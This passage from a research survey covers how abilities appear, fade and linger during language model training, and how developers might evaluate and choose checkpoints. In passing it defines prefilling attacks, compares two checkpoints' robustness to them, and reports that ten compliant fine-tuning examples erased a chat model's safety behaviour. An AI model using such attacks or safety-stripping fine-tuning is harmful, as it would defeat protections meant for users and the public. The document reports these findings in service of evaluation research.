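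Other research supports the claim that shallow methods come first. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models on prompts they could answer by copying a repeated label and on prompts that required finding the label for the right class. The models could already copy at the earliest checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter model could find the right label by 630 billion tokens of training, while the 1-billion-parameter model never learned to.

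An early shallow circuit might also survive unnoticed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), small transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets. For periods of training, some judged unfamiliar kinds of sequences by the first bracket alone, even though their accuracy on familiar kinds was at least 99 percent. The researchers suspect that these networks had learned to suppress an early circuit only on familiar data. This happened in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, so the parallel to large language models is loose.

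Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence that the training data matters. They continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of its original pretraining data. One selection was random, one contained data that had encouraged pattern matching in the original run, and one contained data that had encouraged generalization. The score on successive answers kept swinging with the random data, but it became steadier and moved in the intended direction with each of the other two.

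This suggests that the choice of data can control the swings, but the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary. They selected the data using the same successive-answer test they then used to measure success, so the result doesn't show that the data would steady other behaviours. The experiment also doesn't test whether circuits compete for capacity.

Wen and colleagues suggest that induction heads and successor heads may produce the shallow answers, while function-vector heads carry out the task, but they didn't track these circuits. Measuring the heads at the checkpoints just before and after a sudden drop would test this explanation more directly.

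A shortage of capacity could explain the effect of model size, but so could differences in computation. OLMo3-7B stayed near 0 percent on a letter-counting test with repeated answers throughout pretraining, and mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. OLMo3-32B gave the right answers more often, though it still switched. However, a larger model uses more computation for each token, and the larger models had no advantage when compared at equal total computation instead of equal numbers of tokens.

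The results also complicate the idea that networks favour simple solutions. Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures of complexity, calculated from the models' internal activity and gradients, predicted which checkpoints would generalize. When they used the best layer for each measure, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 in absolute value, but a random baseline reached 0.4 the same way. Checkpoints that generalized well could look either simple or complex. The researchers didn't measure the LLC, so this isn't a direct test of the theory that Carroll and colleagues applied to the regression task.

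### One mode or many?

Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint's tendency to follow the shallow pattern on one dataset usually had a low correlation with its tendency to do so on others. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the name "mode-hopping", that the whole model changes state.

Two of the flipped-label datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, consist of film reviews, yet the correlation between their scores across checkpoints was only 0.43. Scores on one therefore account for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was below 0.1 between review datasets and datasets about topics such as health and computers.

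The researchers suspect that IMDB's longer reviews contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which push the model more strongly towards the ordinary labels. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase both datasets, which changed the wording but kept most of the cues for those labels. Scores on different versions of the same dataset were strongly correlated. The swings therefore depend on the kind of prompt rather than its particular wording.

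Large language models are better described as switching between shallow and general behaviour on particular kinds of problem than on all problems at once. Correlations between test results were higher in larger models, so a checkpoint's behaviour may become more uniform with size, but one test still can't replace the others.

### Evidence from other models

Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in both Apertus models. Apertus has only about 40 public checkpoints, compared with hundreds for OLMo3, so its record is less detailed. No one seems to have independently replicated the large, rapid reversals yet.

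The closest earlier work is *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024). They measured two abilities across checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo, Amber, MiniCPM and other models. The first was recognizing a familiar task and using what the model already knew, which they tested by giving the examples random labels. The second was learning from the examples themselves, which they tested by replacing the labels with meaningless symbols.

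The two abilities often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition, but the frequency alone is weak evidence, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The competition was generally less intense in larger Pythia models, as we would expect if the capacity explanation were right. With only 17 checkpoints per model, the study couldn't detect reversals as brief as the one in OLMo3-32B.

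A similar but much smaller dip appears in *From Copying to Composition* (2026), which tests whether OLMo-2-7B prefers a newly composed answer to a copied one. During a later stage of training, the model preferred the right answer on 63 to 68 percent of prompts at most checkpoints, but on only 55 percent at one.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills first emerge in a similar order across several model families. A model could still switch back and forth between shallow and general behaviour later, because learning skills in a predictable order doesn't mean using them consistently afterwards.

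### Do the swings matter after further training?

Wen and colleagues tested whether the swings matter in practice, not only on artificial prompts. They took two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training.

| Further training | Test | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
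| Mathematics | GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples | Robustness to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. A robust model stops complying even after such a start.

The earlier checkpoint also generalized better on both tests than other checkpoints the researchers sampled around these two, and better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and of the next stage. Those final checkpoints did improve on tasks like the ones in their further training. Springer and colleagues also found that a later checkpoint can do worse after fine-tuning, but they described a gradual loss caused by very long training, while the swings here can reverse.

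The comparison is promising but small. The researchers picked the two checkpoints because they differed consistently on the tests, so the result doesn't show how well the tests would rank checkpoints with middling scores. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the weaker checkpoint scored only about five points higher. The result also applies only to training on example answers. An attempt at reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, failed because the model's reasoning quickly became too short.

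*No Second Run* (2026) supports the broader point that a checkpoint's scores before further training don't fully show how well it can perform afterwards. It compared how checkpoints ranked before and after fine-tuning, and found that the earlier scores missed some of the differences between checkpoints. It doesn't test whether susceptibility to shallow patterns explains those differences.

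## Is an ability that has faded still present in the network?

A low score on an evaluator shows that a network no longer uses an ability, but it doesn't show what happened to the circuit behind it. Training may have erased the circuit, or reused some of its parts for something else, as it did with the second-layer heads in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Or the circuit may still work but have less effect on the output than a stronger one, as copying can in the tea-and-milk example. An ability is latent if the network still has it but doesn't show it in ordinary use.

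### What prompts, classifiers and transplants can show

The simplest test is to change the prompt. If a new prompt brings the ability back without teaching it, the network must still have it, because changing the prompt doesn't change the weights. Failing to bring it back is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since an untried prompt might work.

Ordinary prompts can fail to reveal an ability, even while it is still forming. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced them reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. But every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps when the researchers exaggerated the colour in the prompt or strengthened "blue" in the model's internal representation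 of the prompt. Neither method worked earlier, so they didn't supply the ability themselves.

In a similar test on photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts failed to produce women with hats throughout 2 million training steps, but changing the network's internal representation began to produce them at about 500,000. An ability could fade by the reverse process, if the prompt lost its connection to a circuit that still worked, but these experiments don't test that.

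Researchers can also train a small classifier (confusingly, also called a probe) to read information from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. The classifier may also have learned to work out the answer itself. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, guard against this by training the classifier only on rules the network still follows and testing it on rules the network has stopped following.

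Transplanting weights or activations from an earlier checkpoint into a later one helps locate what changed as the ability faded. If the ability returns, the rest of the later network can still work with the transplanted part. But because that part came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one may not contain the whole circuit.

Partial recovery is harder to interpret, because restoring one component may recover only part of an ability even when the information is intact. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), 30 small networks compressed and reconstructed 16 inputs. Further training suppressed one of these inputs at the output but left the compressed state unchanged. A score for detecting that input, where guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.795 to 0.540. Restoring only the output weights raised it to 0.705, and restoring only the output bias (an added constant) raised it to 0.658. Restoring both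 returned it to 0.795.

### Why fast relearning proves little by itself

Another test is to retrain the network briefly on the lost task and see how fast it recovers. Fast recovery suggests that the ability was still there only if a network that never had it learns more slowly, and either network might learn an easy task quickly. The best comparison is with a network that had similar training but never had the ability.

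Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, give an example without such a comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request. The model's safety score fell from 100 percent to 0, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99 percent. The refusals may have revived the earlier safety training or taught the model to refuse from scratch.

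*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the number of training steps models needed to relearn a lost task with the number they needed to learn it the first time. Pretrained robot-control models needed under 10 percent as many steps, while models without pretraining often needed at least as many. The first round of learning is a better baseline, but the models had learned other tasks in between, which might have made the lost one easier to learn.

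*Lost but not erased* (2026) has a stronger control. A speech model trained on German for 8,400 steps and then switched to French relearned German faster than models that had never trained on German. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the model's earliest layers, so the model probably retained knowledge of the sounds of German more than of its higher-level structure.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability is gone, either. Luo and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. They then returned the missing rules to one network's training text. For a long time after the network had stopped using these rules, it could relearn those at the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. It relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than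 a new network, which learns them in very few steps, because it first had to undo their suppression.

### Evidence from fine-tuning

Most evidence for latent abilities comes from fine-tuning, which differs from fading within one stable training run. Fine-tuning changes the data, so the old ability may no longer be trained at all. It is also usually short and changes the weights less, so old circuits are more likely to survive.

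Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that fine-tuning changes which task a language model infers from a prompt without erasing its abilities, according to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025). A different prompt can then bring back an ability that seemed lost.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, strings always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could count *a* and add one. When *b* had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. A classifier could also still recover the number of *a*s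 from the activations. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around the old ability.

Retraining supports this, though the advantage over control networks was sometimes modest. The networks counted *a* perfectly again after 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if *b* had been rare. Control networks that had originally learned to count *b* instead of *a* needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

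Jain and colleagues also trained models to write stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop. Four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31 to 69 percent of their stories, so they had hardly lost the ability. The other two started retraining at the same level as a control model that had never trained on twists:

| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
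| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models relearned faster than the control. But almost all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small.

Arbitrary facts allow a cleaner test, because a model can't work them out from other facts. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The model answered nearly all correctly when retraining began after those 150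 steps, and 96 percent when retraining began at the end of training on the new people.

A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero, so the knowledge must have survived. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting. Their test wouldn't work for an ability like the pronoun rule, because retraining on some names would teach the model the rule for all of them.

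Facts can also return without any retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer two sets of facts, each with its own pool of possible answers, then trained it on new facts whose answers all came from the second pool. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Early in fine-tuning, the internal representations of the old facts all shifted in the same direction, which favoured the new facts' answers. When the researchers subtracted the effect of this shift from the model's output scores, only the slow decline remained.

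They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on new facts, the old facts were still in the network but had been outcompeted. They took each weight matrix and subtracted the largest single component of its total change since fine-tuning began. This restored most of the lost facts, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit undid part of the fine-tuning, so the model also recalled fewer new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited model that was equally accurate on the new ones.

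An ability that has faded from a network's output can remain latent for a while before it disappears. The networks that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret text that used them. They lost this ability too, but only after orders of magnitude more steps. The time to the first loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to the second was inversely proportional to its square. This is the pattern to expect if random noise in the weight updates gradually damages the old representations.

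The same order of events occurred in a transformer trained first on English and French, then only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. Until that point, retraining brought French back immediately.

A stable pretraining run can continue long after an ability fades, which gives noise more time to damage the circuit behind it. But the training data still contains examples that exercise the ability, which might protect the circuit. No one knows which effect is stronger.

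### Solutions that come and go in reasoning training

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to fading within one run, because the data stayed the same throughout each fine-tuning run. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. They saved eight checkpoints per run and had each one answer every test question once.

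Depending on the model and the test, 6.4 to 56.1 percent of questions had a correct answer at some earlier checkpoint but a wrong one at the last. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but the formula gives shares of all questions. The highest figures come from GPQA, whose questions have four answer options. Guessing independently at all eight checkpoints would produce a figure of 65 percent on such questions. On two mathematics tests without answer options, the range was 6.4 to 29.8 percent.

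Harmon and colleagues propose a correction for guessing. When a test has *k* options, the share of answers that should change from right to wrong by chance is

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (*k* − 1)

Li and colleagues also compared published models before and after fine-tuning. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 35.4 percent on GPQA before and 36.9 percent after, but 15.7 percent of its answers went from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for 13.6 of those 15.7 points, according to the formula.

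Li and colleagues then allowed 64 attempts at each problem in three sets of mathematics contest problems. Spreading the attempts across all eight checkpoints, instead of taking them all from the last, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by over 19, 13 and 4 percentage points on the three sets. The earlier checkpoints could solve problems that the last one rarely solved. But because the extra solutions came from those earlier checkpoints, they don't show that the last one still had the ability.

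### Fading within one pretraining run

The best evidence that an ability can remain in the network after it fades is OLMo3-32B's sudden collapse and recovery on the successive-answers test of Wen and colleagues. The model's scores on common datasets stayed stable, so it could probably still subtract when it was giving the wrong answers. The speed of the recovery is weaker evidence, because the recovery took about 20 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many as the Pythia models needed to form induction heads, so the model had time to relearn a circuit.

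The loss of the pronoun rule looks more like erasure. In TinyStories models at their best checkpoints, Li and Sreedhar found a direction in the activations that separated female from male names, and removing it eliminated most of the preference for "she". In web models that had lost the rule, removing such a direction never changed the margin by more than 0.22. The name's gender was also hard to read from these models, and transplanting single components restored little of the rule.

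This evidence isn't conclusive, because restoring several components together might have worked better. The web models had also followed the rule only weakly, even at their peak. Their peak margins were between 1.1 and 1.9, compared with 13.8 to 22.3 in the TinyStories models, so there was less of a circuit to find. The failed attempts to restore the rule are also inconclusive, because they used new models.

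In the image-labelling network, the evidence favours reuse of the attention heads. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tokens. Anand and colleagues quickly trained GPT-2 to handle them, but this shows only that the model could learn to do so, not that it had kept an earlier ability.

A controlled relearning test is still missing for networks that lost an ability during one stable training run. Researchers could take checkpoints from progressively later points after the ability faded and retrain each on examples that a network can solve only with that ability. They would compare these checkpoints with a randomly initialized network and with one that trained equally long on the original data but never acquired the ability.

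The image-labelling network would suit this test well. Researchers have prevented in-context learning from forming in it by blocking attention to the previous token, and the later strategy still developed. They could remove the block and retrain both this network and an ordinary one in which in-context learning had faded. If the ordinary network learned faster, some trace of its earlier ability must have survived. If both learned equally fast but faster than a new network, the advantage would more likely come from parts that the later strategy had built.

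## Which checkpoints should be evaluated, and which one kept?

Developers don't need to revive a faded ability if they saved a checkpoint that still shows it. To choose that checkpoint, they have to test for the ability during training, tell real changes from noise, and decide how much improvement from later training to give up.

### How often to test

A developer who tests only the last checkpoint can't tell whether a missing ability faded or never formed. The developer can recover a faded ability from an earlier checkpoint, but needs different data or a different model to get one that never formed. The training loss can keep falling in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

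Testing at intervals can miss an ability too. After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If an ability lasts 300 steps and is equally likely to start at any point between two checkpoints, there is a 30% chance that a checkpoint falls within its lifetime. With checkpoints every 300 steps, one would fall within that time. With checkpoints every 100 steps, about three would, which might be enough to show the rise and fall.

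Testing only some of the saved checkpoints further lowers the chance of catching a short-lived ability. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of five small Pythia models nine more times with new random seeds, making ten runs per size. To save computing time, they tested only every 10,000th step after step 3,000. At that spacing, the chance is 0.03 for the 300-step ability.

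Repeating a run helps if the timing varies. With 1,000-step spacing and independent timing, the probability that the ability is present at a checkpoint in at least one of ten runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. But van der Wal and colleagues found that runs with different seeds went through the same phases at about the same steps, so an ability that falls between checkpoints in one run may do so in all ten. Pythia's early checkpoints are better suited to detecting short-lived abilities, because they come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

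### Separating real change from noise

Scores vary between neighbouring checkpoints even when nothing important has changed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. They also trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between late checkpoints also tended to have more variation between runs (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can therefore estimate roughly which benchmarks are noisy.

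Individual answers are less stable than average scores. From about step 10,000, agreement between Pythia runs with different seeds was around 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. It is therefore only weak evidence of a lost ability when a checkpoint misses a few questions that an earlier one answered correctly.

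Repeated runs can also show that a decline is real. In the Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters, median accuracy across the ten seeds fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the late degradation Godey and colleagues found was probably not an accident of one run. Only two of the 50 runs ended with unusual accuracy for their size, and those were the two in which the loss had spiked. The loss is therefore still useful for detecting unstable training.

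Evaluating only one checkpoint can reverse the result of an experiment. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 500 steps of training on artificial bracket sequences help a model that then trains on ordinary data. It compared models with and without this warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and training data. In half of the combinations, the difference on BLiMP, a test of grammar, had the opposite sign at the last checkpoint from its average over six late checkpoints. In one case, the warm-up seemed to raise the score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but it lowered the score by 0.28 on average. The difference in average score on ten other benchmarks never changed sign in this way.

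Averaging over checkpoints isn't always more accurate, because it also smooths away real changes. In a longer run, the warm-up's effect on BLiMP went from −0.7 points after 84 billion tokens to −15.5 after 100 billion, while its effect on the other benchmarks improved. That change is far larger than the variation in the shorter runs, where the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points. But the effect is a difference between two models, so it's unclear which one changed, and one checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether the change would last.

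Developers can judge a drop by its size and by how long it lasts. OLMo3-32B's collapse on the successive-answers test was about 40 times the sampling error, so a single checkpoint was enough to rule out an unlucky choice of questions. Confirming a small decline takes more checkpoints. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the chance of five checkpoints in a row all scoring at least one standard deviation below the true average would be about 1 in 10,000. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the real chance higher.

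### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

When the checkpoint with the highest score is chosen, that score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of 20 such errors is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so the highest score will be about 61.9 percent. On new questions, the same checkpoint will score about 60 percent. With 100 checkpoints, the expected excess grows to 2.5 standard deviations.

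If the checkpoints really differ, the checkpoint with the highest score will keep part of its lead on new questions. It should keep about half of its lead over the average when the real differences between checkpoints and the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation. Developers therefore need one set of questions for choosing a checkpoint and another for reporting how good it is.

The same bias affects safety tests. If a developer tests 20 equally risky checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest measured risk, that checkpoint will look safer than it is by the same 1.9 standard deviations.

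### Benchmarks chosen because scores rise

Developers often choose benchmarks to use during training by how steadily scores rise. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a method of preparing web text for pretraining, uses 11 benchmarks on which small models score above chance, improve during training and get similar scores across runs. These criteria come from FineWeb, an earlier collection of web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) acknowledges that it evaluated models only on academic benchmarks, without any instruction tuning.

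Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024) turns these criteria into numerical thresholds. The company tested 185 tasks in nine languages on models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. Tasks needed an average Spearman correlation of at least 0.5 between training step and score. This rank correlation equals 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint. Tasks also needed scores above chance, little variation between seeds and a stable ranking of models. The company kept 96 tasks. The dashboard of MultiSynt, another multilingual project, offers a similar filter.

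An invented example shows which kinds of decline would pass the Spearman requirement.

| Scores at eight checkpoints | Spearman correlation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 45, 65, 85, 75, 55, 35, 15 | −0.19 | Rejected |
| 20, 30, 40, 55, 65, 75, 85, 50 | 0.76 | Kept |

The filter rejects a task on which performance peaks halfway and then collapses, but it keeps one on which performance falls by 35 points at the end. It also can't detect a decline that begins after 30 billion tokens. The criteria are reasonable for comparing datasets using short training runs. But rising scores on the remaining tasks are poor evidence that abilities last, because the filter has already removed many tasks on which scores fell.

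Selecting for low noise has a similar effect. Heineman and colleagues recommend benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio, where signal is the spread of scores between models and noise is the variation between one model's late checkpoints. This ratio predicted fairly well whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones. However, the ratio treats all variation between late checkpoints as noise. OLMo3-32B's swings on successive answers would count against that test, even though the swings make the test informative.

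Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise by scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. With this score, small models' results on Minerva Math ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as larger models' results 90 percent of the time, up from 51 percent. The score is incomplete for a fading ability because it leaves out the competing answer. For example, researchers had to compare the probabilities of both names to see that Pythia-160M preferred the repeated one.

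### Stopping, averaging or keeping several

Developers have four main options once they know how an ability changes during training.

| Option | When it helps most | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop early, based on a targeted probe | One ability matters more than the rest | Gives up later improvement in other abilities |
| Average the weights of several checkpoints | Performance fluctuates around a steady level | May not restore an ability after a lasting decline |
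| Keep several checkpoints | Different checkpoints are best at different tasks | Needs storage and a way to choose between them |
| Choose after further training | Developers will fine-tune the model before use | Requires fine-tuning every candidate |

Early stopping suits models with a narrow purpose. It preserved the general method in modular arithmetic, and it can stop a diffusion model's training before copying begins. A general language model loses much more when training stops early. ZGCM-1 kept improving on every benchmark its developers tested, so stopping early to save one grammatical rule would sacrifice far more than it saved.

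Smoothing the scores makes it easier to decide when to stop, but it can hide a brief collapse. Heineman and colleagues found that using a moving average of each model's scores made the ranking of partly trained models agree more often with their ranking at the end of training, at almost any point in training. But suppose each smoothed score is 80 percent of the previous smoothed score plus 20 percent of the new one. If a model has been scoring 81 percent and then scores 0 once, its smoothed score falls only to about 65 percent. Developers should look at the original scores as well.

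Averaging weights can change which checkpoint is best. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect for weight averaging, ensembling, which combines the predictions of several networks, and temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident a network is. Developers apply all three after training. The paper uses the term "post-hoc reversal" for cases where one checkpoint is better than another before such a method is applied but worse afterward.

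The effect was strongest on data with many wrong labels. On a set of small photographs with about 40 percent of the labels wrong, single networks made the fewest errors at about epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). When the researchers averaged each network's weights over all epochs so far and then combined eight such networks, the combination made the fewest errors at about epoch 60. Choosing the epoch after these steps rather than before them lowered the error rate from 44.3 to 42.9 percent.

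Ranjan and colleagues explain that a network keeps learning useful patterns from the correct labels while it memorizes the wrong ones. Its predictions changed between epochs about twice as often for mislabelled images as for correctly labelled ones. Averaging therefore cancels much of the memorization but keeps more of what the network learned from correct labels.

Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints without changing any of their answers. It divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data.

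| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss before scaling | Loss after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Later | 80% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The later checkpoint is more accurate but too confident, so its loss is higher until scaling lowers its confidence to 80 percent. Scaling can't restore the pronoun rule, because "he" stays more probable than "she" wherever it was before.

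A similar reversal occurred when Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on a collection of chats. Epochs 1 and 2 swapped ranks on held-out text, and epochs 2 and 3 swapped ranks on MMLU. Averaging, ensembling and scaling improved MMLU results more than 1.5 times as much when the researchers chose the epoch after applying these methods instead of before. The exact figure is uncertain because individual runs varied a lot.

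These experiments mostly concern overfitting, in which performance on ordinary held-out data gets worse, so they don't show that averaging protects a fading ability. Averaging might steady a network that alternates between two strategies, and averaging five OLMo3-32B checkpoints did make the swings smaller. If one strategy has permanently replaced another, an average of late checkpoints contains only the replacement. An average across the whole transition would combine weights that work differently, and might not perform either strategy well.

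Keeping several checkpoints lets developers postpone choosing one, and lets researchers apply probes they thought of only after training. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 100 checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes, or more if developers also save what they need to resume training. Checkpoints can also be used together. Li, Xu and colleagues solved more mathematics problems by spreading their attempts across eight of them.

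Developers who plan to fine-tune a model should compare checkpoints after fine-tuning, because some later checkpoints are harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. Tests of shallow behaviour could narrow the choice, though the evidence for these tests comes mainly from one pair of OLMo3-32B checkpoints.

### The case for studying training itself

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers should treat a finished model as a snapshot of a process and ask why its behaviour developed. They criticize the habit of training a model first and correcting its faults afterwards. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias in place.

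One proposal is to judge progress by three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a model's properties before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Developers can already use smaller models to predict a larger model's loss, but they can seldom predict particular abilities or biases.

Studying only finished networks can mislead researchers. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class, so they seemed useful for understanding a network. Later research found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training. In another example, partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which text the finished model would memorize.

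Biderman and colleagues also argue that trial and error is not enough, because it gives little warning of failures and little guidance at the next scale. They answer the objection that networks are too complex for theory by arguing that even approximate regularities, such as those for the loss, are useful. They accept that developers can't wait for a complete theory before reducing harm, but they expect corrections made after training to remain fragile.

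Transient capabilities support their argument, because a final checkpoint may contain no sign that the model once had an ability. But their paper calls for research and doesn't test a method of choosing checkpoints. Its goal of intervening during training is still hard to achieve for abilities that fade. Li and Sreedhar, for instance, added passages that supported the pronoun rule and still couldn't make it last.

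### What safety rules ask developers to test

Rules for the most capable models focus on dangerous abilities that might appear. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies it studied commit developers to testing whether models are approaching capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. As a model nears a threshold, the policies call for stronger protection of its weights and restrictions on its use.

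Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to run simple evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, and must justify their choice. They must also complete a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market. METR (2025) describes a framework with similar trigger points for light and full evaluations.

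The code doesn't require developers to test at any particular interval or to keep intermediate checkpoints. For example, a developer who tested a model after 25, 50 and 100 percent of its planned training would miss an ability that appeared at 60 percent and faded by 90 percent. The code is voluntary, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the act's rules on general-purpose models.

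Testing the finished model thoroughly makes sense because it is the one people will use. Earlier checkpoints also matter if developers use or release them, or if fine-tuning could bring a faded ability back. If a dangerous ability appears only briefly during training, that is a reason to test whether fine-tuning the final model restores it. Developers should also set their limits in advance, so that they can't pick whichever checkpoint happens to pass. The code requires developers to define acceptable levels of risk before they decide on a release, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers one of its strengths.

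One experiment on an open model suggests that safety-relevant behaviour can get worse as pretraining continues. Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo3-32B checkpoints after the same safety training, and the later one was much less robust to prefilling attacks. But two checkpoints aren't enough to establish a steady decline. The comparison also doesn't show whether a dangerous ability or a safe behaviour has ever faded while a company trained a model it later released.

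### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for finding and keeping transient capabilities, but the evidence supports these steps:

1. Before training, choose the abilities that matter and write a probe for each. Include prompts where a common pattern leads to the wrong answer, and control prompts where it leads to the right one. Set aside some of the questions for the final measurement.
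2. Decide the shortest lifetime worth detecting and test at least that often, with extra tests early in training. If storage is limited, run the probes more often than you save checkpoints, and save one whenever a score changes sharply.
3. Record the probabilities of both the right answer and its main competitor, as well as accuracy. Keep probes on which scores fall or fluctuate, even if they are unsuitable for comparing datasets.
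4. When a score drops, test neighbouring checkpoints and reworded questions. Repeat the run with another seed if you can afford to, or repeat it with a smaller model, whose timing may differ.
5. Make a shortlist that includes the last checkpoint, an average of several late ones, and the checkpoints that did best on the most important probes. Put each through the fine-tuning and other changes planned for the finished model, and only then choose between them.
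6. Measure the chosen model on the questions you set aside, and run the full safety assessment on that exact version. Keep the other shortlisted checkpoints in case a later probe reveals an ability that the chosen one lacks.
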